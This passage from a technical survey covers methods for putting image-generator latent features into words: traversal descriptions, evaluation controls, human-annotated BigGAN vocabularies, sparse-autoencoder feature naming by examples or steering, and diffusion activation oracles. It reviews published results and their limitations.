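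Keeping the generator fixed also removes a confound that Ross and colleagues discuss. Some generators can produce fewer different images, which makes them easier to search. The groups would need to be fairly large, though, because with 15 people in each and the spread found for the dSprites VAE, labels would have to raise completion by about 24 percentage points to stand out from chance variation.

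### Control conditions

A high score is easier to trust if the same procedure fails when it ought to.

| Control | What to do | Result to expect from a sound procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Describe rows made by moving the same distance along random directions | Mostly "No clear explanation" |
| Shuffled frames | Put the images of one row in random order and ask for a new description | No steady increase or decrease |
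| Reversed frames | Show the row backwards | The same factor, with the opposite direction |
| New base images | Repeat the traversal from images the describer never saw | The same change |
| Swapped descriptions | Pair each row with another variable's description | The judge rejects the pairing |
| Random decoder weights | Generate rows with an untrained decoder | No description of a meaningful factor |

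Shuffling the images is an easy way to test whether a multimodal model uses their order. Five images have 120 possible orders, and only two of them show a steady change. If the model still reports that the object "grows from left to right" after the shuffle, it is probably inferring this from the range of sizes rather than their order.

Random controls also show how much of a score comes from supplying any plausible text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested this with Llama-3, a language model. Telling a predictor which input sentence mattered most to Llama-3 raised exact-match accuracy in predicting Llama-3's answers by 16.9 points, but naming a random sentence raised it by 4.5 points. About a quarter of the gain therefore didn't depend on choosing the right sentence.

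The control with random weights comes from research on methods that score how much each input matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the original form, in which the explanation should change substantially when random values replace the network's weights. The paper calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A procedure that confidently names an untrained decoder's variables has clearly failed, but one that leaves them unnamed may still describe a trained decoder incorrectly.

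A description may fail on a new base image because the picture is unrealistic. Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that a VAE can produce artefacts when users move beyond the known data points. Encoding held-out images and first testing a moderate range, such as −1.5 to 1.5, reduces this risk. If a description holds in that range and fails only near ±3, that limit can be added to the description.

### What changes with photographs

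CelebA-HQ, AFHQ and LSUN-Church have no list of true factors, so a measuring network can't cover everything that might change. Specialised programs can measure some properties. A head-pose estimator can test "the head turns left", and the average colour of a marked region can test "the hair becomes lighter". Such measurements can refute a description but can't show that it is complete, because something nobody measured, such as the background, may also have changed.

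General-purpose image models are a weaker substitute for these programs. Gu and colleagues argue that CLIP and an object detector may not reliably identify fine differences between species, so they tested predictions on held-out images instead. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also keeps its evaluation images separate from the images used to produce the explanations.

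The same matching test can be used on photographs, but accuracy depends on the subject. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, descriptions alone gave 71.1% to 74.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, but only 59.0% to 62.8% on birds and cars. Directions in a face generator produce similarly fine differences, so a low score there could reflect a hard comparison rather than a poor description. The version of the test with example traversals helps to determine which.

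If a diffusion model has only one direction to test, the other rows can show five random directions, scaled to change the picture about as much as the tested one does. Without that scaling, the judge could just pick the row that changes most visibly.

To find what a description of photographs leaves out, people can list every difference between the first and last images of each row before they read the description. If most of them list a change in the background and the description doesn't mention it, the description is incomplete. Slider tests need a better measure of similarity for photographs than pixel agreement. Even with MNIST digits, eight of ten participants in a smaller study by Ross and colleagues said the agreement score didn't match how similar the images looked.

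### When the judge repeats the describer's mistake

A false description can get a perfect score in the matching test if the judge makes the same mistake as the describer. In the 2024 workshop study, GPT-4-vision mistook a turning wall for a change in background colour. A judge that made the same mistake would match "The background changes colour" to the row with the turning wall and be marked correct all ten times.

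Using one model for both roles makes this more likely. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. A judge from another developer should help, but different models can share weaknesses, and current models are still much worse than people at seeing how objects move and turn. For tasks that depend on fine visual detail, Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review or task-specific measurements.

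A decoy can expose the shared mistake. In the wall example, the decoy could be a seventh row of original 3DShapes images in which only the wall's colour changes. A judge who can see the difference will choose the decoy for "The background changes colour", which shows that the description doesn't fit the variable's own row. For photographs, some decoys can be made with an ordinary image editor, for instance by recolouring one picture's background in steps.

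### A minimum protocol

The following protocol combines the tests above for a generator with six latent variables. None of the studies discussed here has run the whole protocol, and its numbers are suggestions.

1. Fix all six descriptions, including any refusals, before generating test images.
2. Draw ten new base codes and generate five images per variable from each, which makes 300 images.
3. If the true factors are known, measure how each one changes. Require the main factor and its direction to be right, and report F1 for the full set of factors.
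4. Run ten matching trials per description, with shuffled rows, a "none of these" option and a judge from a different developer. Rows for refused variables stay in as alternatives. Require at least six correct out of ten, and check that the judge rarely picks the same row for other descriptions.
5. Have people repeat at least two trials per description. With photographs, have them do all of the trials and also list the changes that each description leaves out.
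6. Run the random-direction and shuffled-frame controls, and add decoys for factors that the multimodal model is known to confuse. If the original prompt named a property, include the false-property control as well.
7. Report the results for each description separately. For each refusal, report whether the measurements or the human judges found a clear change.

If a description fails and someone rewrites it, testing the revision requires ten new base codes, because the writer has now seen the old ones.

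## Other ways to put a latent feature into words

The protocol's tests work for any description, not just one from a traversal. Researchers have also named latent features using words from human annotators, the images that activate a feature most, and language models trained to read a network's activations. Each method uses different evidence, so the names mean different things.

| Method | What the describer receives | What the answer is about |
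|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Generated images along which one latent variable or direction changes | How that variable or direction affects the image |
| Human vocabulary | One image before and after a shift along a direction | Which direction goes with a given word |
| Examples | The images that activate a feature most | When the feature is active |
| Steering an encoder | The activations of a blank image with the feature added | What an attached language model reads from the feature |
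| Activation reading | The activations of one unfinished image | What that image will show |

### A vocabulary from human annotators

For *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) paid people to describe how images change along latent directions. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Like a VAE's decoder, BigGAN turns a vector of latent variables into an image in one pass. It also takes a class as input, such as "kitchen" or "lake".

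Random directions in BigGAN tend to change many things at once, so Schwettmann and colleagues searched for more selective ones. They started from a random vector of length 1 and adjusted it to minimize how much adding it changed a chosen layer's output. They also kept directions for different layers perpendicular. Later layers control finer details, so directions for different layers tend to change the picture at different levels of detail.

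The search produced 20 directions for each of 64 base codes, or 1,280 in total. The researchers applied each direction to four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets). For each combination, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image before and after the shift and described the difference in a sentence or two. Workers earned $0.06 per description, or about $307 for all 5,120.

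Most descriptions mention several changes, for example snow, a bluer sky and dark clouds. Schwettmann and colleagues separated these with a regression. They first reduced each description to a list of words and counted phrases such as "less green" as movement away from green. They then solved

$$\min_E \; \|WE - D\|^2 + \lambda\|E\|^2$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction that someone described. An entry of $W$ is 1 if the description contains the word, and the rows of $E$ are the unknown directions for single words. The first term makes the word directions in a description add up to the direction described. For example, if one direction is described as "snow, dark" and another as just "snow", the vector for "dark" is roughly the first direction minus the second.

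The second term, with $\lambda = 100$, keeps the vectors short. If 20 descriptions share a word, contain no other words and all have the same direction, that word's vector has a length of $20/120 \approx 0.17$. With 200 such descriptions, the length is $200/300 \approx 0.67$. Rescaling the vectors therefore makes sense before comparing the effects of rare and common words.

The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct words, of which 1,372 occurred more than once. To test the resulting directions, the researchers showed new workers a word, a starting image and four altered versions of it. One version used the direction for that word and the other three used directions for other words, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

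| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New base codes, same kind of scene | 66% |
| A different kind of scene | 39% |
| Two words combined | 44% |

The directions transferred well to new base codes, where 94% of words were recognised more often than chance, but much less well to new kinds of scene. The paper's text states that people recognised concepts in a different scene "a majority of the time", but its table gives 37% to 43%. Some failures are unsurprising, since kitchen words such as "appliances" have no obvious meaning in a lake scene.

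The two-word test was harder because some of the wrong options contained one of the correct words. People who answered incorrectly tended to choose one of these options.

Accuracy also depended on the type of word. Among the 20 most common words for each kind of scene, people recognised attributes (mostly colour and light) 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry, such as size and angle, 47%. "Blue" scored 100% in kitchens and lakes, while "angle" scored 13% in kitchens (two of 15 answers). A simple image classifier also did worst on geometry, so the directions for these words may not produce consistent changes. If a multimodal model has difficulty naming a geometric change in a traversal, the cause could therefore be the generator as well as limits in the model's visual ability.

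Schwettmann and colleagues also collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions and scored them against each other using BLEU. The average was 7.17 out of 100. GPT-4o reached 25.40 for one generator in *LatentExplainer*, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the workers described complex scenes without a shared prompt about the generator's assumptions. The low average still shows that people who independently describe the same change can use few of the same phrases.

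This method suits someone who wants editing controls named with words people use. It can handle directions that change several things, but it needs many descriptions and would not work for a VAE with six latent variables. It also assumes that a word corresponds to roughly the same direction throughout the latent space. This assumption is risky in diffusion models, where Park and colleagues had trouble transferring directions between images at later denoising steps.

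A multimodal model could write the descriptions more cheaply than people, since the regression doesn't require human ones. People would then only need to take the recognition test. With 15 answers per word at $0.06 each, testing one word costs $0.90.

### Names from examples and from steering

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando et al.) compares two ways of naming sparse autoencoder features in vision encoders. These encoders turn images into vectors that a language model can read. They don't generate images, so the results are only indirect evidence about naming features in a generator.

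They studied the encoders of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on activations from a middle layer. They then produced names in three ways:

- **Examples.** Find the five images with the highest average activation of the feature. Mask the regions where it is inactive, or mark the active regions with a green heatmap, and ask the multimodal model what the images have in common.
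- **Steering.** Give the encoder a plain white image, add the feature's vector to the activations at every position, and ask the attached language model to describe what the image highlights.
- **Both.** Show the five example images and add the feature's vector to their activations at the same time.

Shabalin and colleagues used the example-based method for features in FLUX, an image generator. In steering, the language model instead receives a blank image, and the researcher adds a vector to that image's activations. The model never receives an image that contains the feature, so any visual content in its answer should come from the added vector.

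Ferrando and colleagues scored the names with four metrics:

- **Intersection over union (IoU).** A segmentation model marks the part of an image that fits the name. The score is the Jaccard index of that part and the region where the feature is active.
- **CLIP score.** This is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the name and of the active image regions.
- **Synthetic activation score.** Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generates images from the name, and the score is how strongly they activate the feature.
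- **AUROC.** This is the probability that one of these generated images activates the feature more than a random photograph from the ImageNet test set does. A useless name should score about 0.5.

The table shows the scores for Gemma 3. Where there are two values, they come from the versions with masks and heatmaps.

| Method | IoU | CLIP score | Synthetic activation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
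| Steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Examples | 0.198–0.211 | 0.187–0.190 | 0.330–0.364 | 0.723–0.791 |
| Both | 0.203–0.216 | 0.189–0.193 | 0.461–0.505 | 0.788–0.838 |

Names based on examples scored higher on AUROC than names based on steering, and names based on both scored highest. The ranking was the same for InternVL3 and for a later layer of Gemma 3.

The four metrics are not equally informative. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues replaced each of 1,000 feature vectors with a random one of the same length. The AUROC for steering fell from 0.691 to 0.439, and synthetic activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008. But the CLIP score only fell from 0.186 to 0.179, so names produced by random vectors scored 96% as high as real ones. The small differences in the CLIP column therefore mean little.

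The control also helps check for a possible flaw in AUROC, which compares generated images with real photographs. If generated images activated most features more strongly than real ones do, even meaningless names would score above 0.5. The random vectors scored below 0.5, so generated images do not seem to have this effect.

### Why examples favour the foreground

The images that most strongly activate a feature often share other content too. In one case from *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the example-based name was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering produced a description of intertwining branches with small berries, and the combined method produced "Flowering tree branch". The feature apparently responds to branches, but the photographs also contain birds, which are more noticeable.

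To measure this bias, Ferrando and colleagues selected the 300 features for which steering and examples differed most in IoU. They counted how often steering named something in the background while another method named an animal. For Gemma 3 with heatmaps, steering named something in the background and examples named an animal for 125 features. The paper's table lists this as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage it gives for the same count with InternVL3.

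The combined method actually named an animal for 116 features (38.7%), so adding steering reduced the bias by three percentage points, not the nine that the misprint suggests. Masking reduced it much more, to 23 features (7.7%) with examples alone, but masks gave a lower AUROC than heatmaps. All these percentages come from features chosen because the methods disagreed, so the bias is probably less common among features in general.

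Steering has a different problem in that the model can invent content even when no feature has been added. Given only a blank image, Gemma 3 27B described a stylised bird in flight, though the smaller 4B and 12B versions correctly described a blank white space. Running the prompt on an unmodified blank image first therefore gives a baseline, and any feature name that resembles it is suspect.

### Cost and use with image generators

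Steering takes less computation per feature. The Gemma 3 encoder represents an image with 4,096 vectors, so five example images require 20,480, while the blank image used for steering requires 4,096. The example-based method must also run a whole image collection through the encoder, but only once for all features. Both methods first need a sparse autoencoder, which took about six hours to train for Gemma 3 on one H100 graphics card.

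An image generator usually has no language model attached to its activations, so this form of steering doesn't transfer directly. Researchers can instead use the traversal method, in which they steer the generator and show the resulting images to a multimodal model.

The example-based method also works for VAEs. For each latent variable, a researcher could collect the real images with the highest and lowest encoder means and ask a multimodal model what distinguishes the two groups. Suppose the images at one end mostly show women with light hair. The multimodal model might name the variable "female", while a traversal shows only the hair getting lighter. The name would then reflect a correlation between sex and hair color in the data, even though the decoder uses the variable only to change hair color.

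Agreement between the two methods is also evidence that a name is accurate. For both encoders, example-based names that were more similar to the steering names had higher AUROC and synthetic activation. This agreement should be more informative than a high certainty score, which compares repeated answers about the same images.

Examples are the natural choice for finding out when a feature is active, or for working with a network that takes images as input but doesn't generate them. A traversal shows more directly how a latent variable changes generated images.

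### Reading a diffusion model's activations

A language model can also learn to interpret activations without seeing any image. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another language model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the interpreting model identified a secret word that the other model had been trained not to output.

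Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, extended the idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They call their reader the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) and train it as follows:

1. Generate one image from each of 500,000 prompts, using 28 denoising steps, and save the activations at steps 6, 13 and 21.
2. Have GPT-5.6 Luna, a multimodal model, write five questions and answers per image. Two concern details stated in the prompt, and three concern visible details that the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for instance, a question might ask about the letter's colour.
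3. Discard questions that a language model can answer confidently without the prompt or the image.
4. Compress the 1,024 activation vectors from a layer into 64 and insert them into the input of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model.
5. Train the compression network and a set of adapters in Llama to produce the correct answers.

The final training set has about 2.5 million question–answer pairs. Each of the three denoising steps gets its own DAO, which takes 8.5 to 9 days to train on one A100 graphics card. A reader for a narrower subject can be smaller. Yamamoto and colleagues describe a study by Dahary and colleagues that used 150,000 pairs from 2,000 prompts, all about images of a single person.

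### DAO compared with reading the unfinished image

A simpler way to find out what an unfinished image will show is to have a multimodal model read the estimate of the finished picture available at every denoising step. *SliderSpace* also uses these estimates. Yamamoto and colleagues gave them to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and compared its answers with DAO's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at step 6, according to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

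| Model and input | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| DAO, no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO, activations from another image | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, estimated image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO, correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

DAO clearly uses the activations, which account for about 31 of its 66.6 percentage points on the open questions, but it can answer more than a third of these questions without them. It also trained on millions of similar questions, while Llama-3.2-Vision received no special training on blurred intermediate images, so DAO's lead could come partly from its training. Training Llama-3.2-Vision on the same questions would show how much.

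The questions about details left open are especially important because activations also contain information about the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this information can make activation readers look better than they are. On six factual tasks, a Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64%, the same as the ordinary Llama model reading the original text. The paper also found that a reader's answers often reflect its own knowledge rather than that of the model whose activations it reads.

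Yamamoto and colleagues therefore tested models that could read the image prompt. These models answered about 80% to 90% of the questions about details stated in the prompt, so DAO is a poor substitute for reading it. But on details the prompt left open, DAO did better at every step than Llama-3.2-Vision did when given both the prompt and the estimated image.

DAO's accuracy also shows when different details become readable. After step 6, its accuracy improved little for layout, lighting and viewpoint, but more for texture, clothing and colour. This fits the finding by Park and colleagues that earlier edits change coarser attributes. However, DAO may answer wrongly at step 6 either because the information isn't there yet or because DAO can't read it.

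### Using DAO to change the image

DAO can also guide the generator towards an attribute. For a pencil sketch, Yamamoto and colleagues ask which medium the image is made in and supply a desired answer, "Pencil", and an undesired one, "Photography". They then train an adapter on the generator to minimise

$$\mathrm{softplus}\left(\ell(a^-) - \ell(a^+)\right)$$

where $\ell(a^+)$ and $\ell(a^-)$ are the average log-probabilities per token that DAO assigns to the desired and undesired answers. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, gets smaller as the desired answer becomes more likely than the other. A second loss term discourages unrelated changes.

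They tested eight attributes, including watercolour, rain and golden-hour lighting, on 32 new prompts each. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the attribute appeared. They limited the average change, measured with DreamSim, which scores how different two images look, so that a method couldn't succeed by replacing the whole picture. The comparison included Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter from a pair of contrasting phrases, and a version that replaces DAO with Llama-3.2-Vision.

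| Largest average change allowed | DAO | Concept Sliders | Llama-3.2-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.6% | 56.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 75.8% | 31.2% |

DAO's lead is largest when the picture is allowed to change only a little. Its answers must therefore depend on activations that affect the finished image, at least for these attributes. The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each method's strength on the same prompts that they used to score it.

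DAO can also help locate the parts of the generator that control an attribute, which a traversal does not show. For five attributes, such as door colour, Yamamoto and colleagues ranked 1,375 components by how much they influenced DAO's answer. They then replaced the outputs of the top 32 with those from a generation in which the attribute was different, such as one with a blue door instead of a red one. The image took on the new attribute 86.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for randomly chosen components.

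### Why DAO does not name a direction

DAO answers questions about one image at one step, so an answer that a person's hair will be blond doesn't identify a latent direction that controls hair colour. The direction's vector alone would also be unlike any input DAO was trained on, because a direction is a difference between activations.

Comparisons could still help to name a direction. A researcher could generate ten pairs of images, with and without a shift along the direction, and ask DAO the same 20 questions about each image, for 400 answers in total. If the answer about hair changes from dark to blond in nine of the ten pairs and the other answers stay the same, the direction probably lightens hair. The 20 questions would limit what the test can find, although some could be as broad as "Describe the image".

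Since the finished images exist by then, a multimodal model could describe them directly without nine days of training. DAO is more useful for questions about the unfinished image, such as at which step a direction starts to affect hair colour. Answering this would require several DAOs, because each is less accurate on activations from steps far from the one it was trained on. Yamamoto and colleagues tested only one generator and did not check the automatic judgements against human ones, though two AI judges agreed on over 90% of DAO's answers at step 6.

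Activation readers can also invent details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) recommend that readers of language models filter answers by their agreement, as with the certainty score. When the task was to find a secret word, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. Requiring at least 80% agreement among ten answers raised it to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 100 cases, the filter would keep about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, and discard roughly 28 correct ones.
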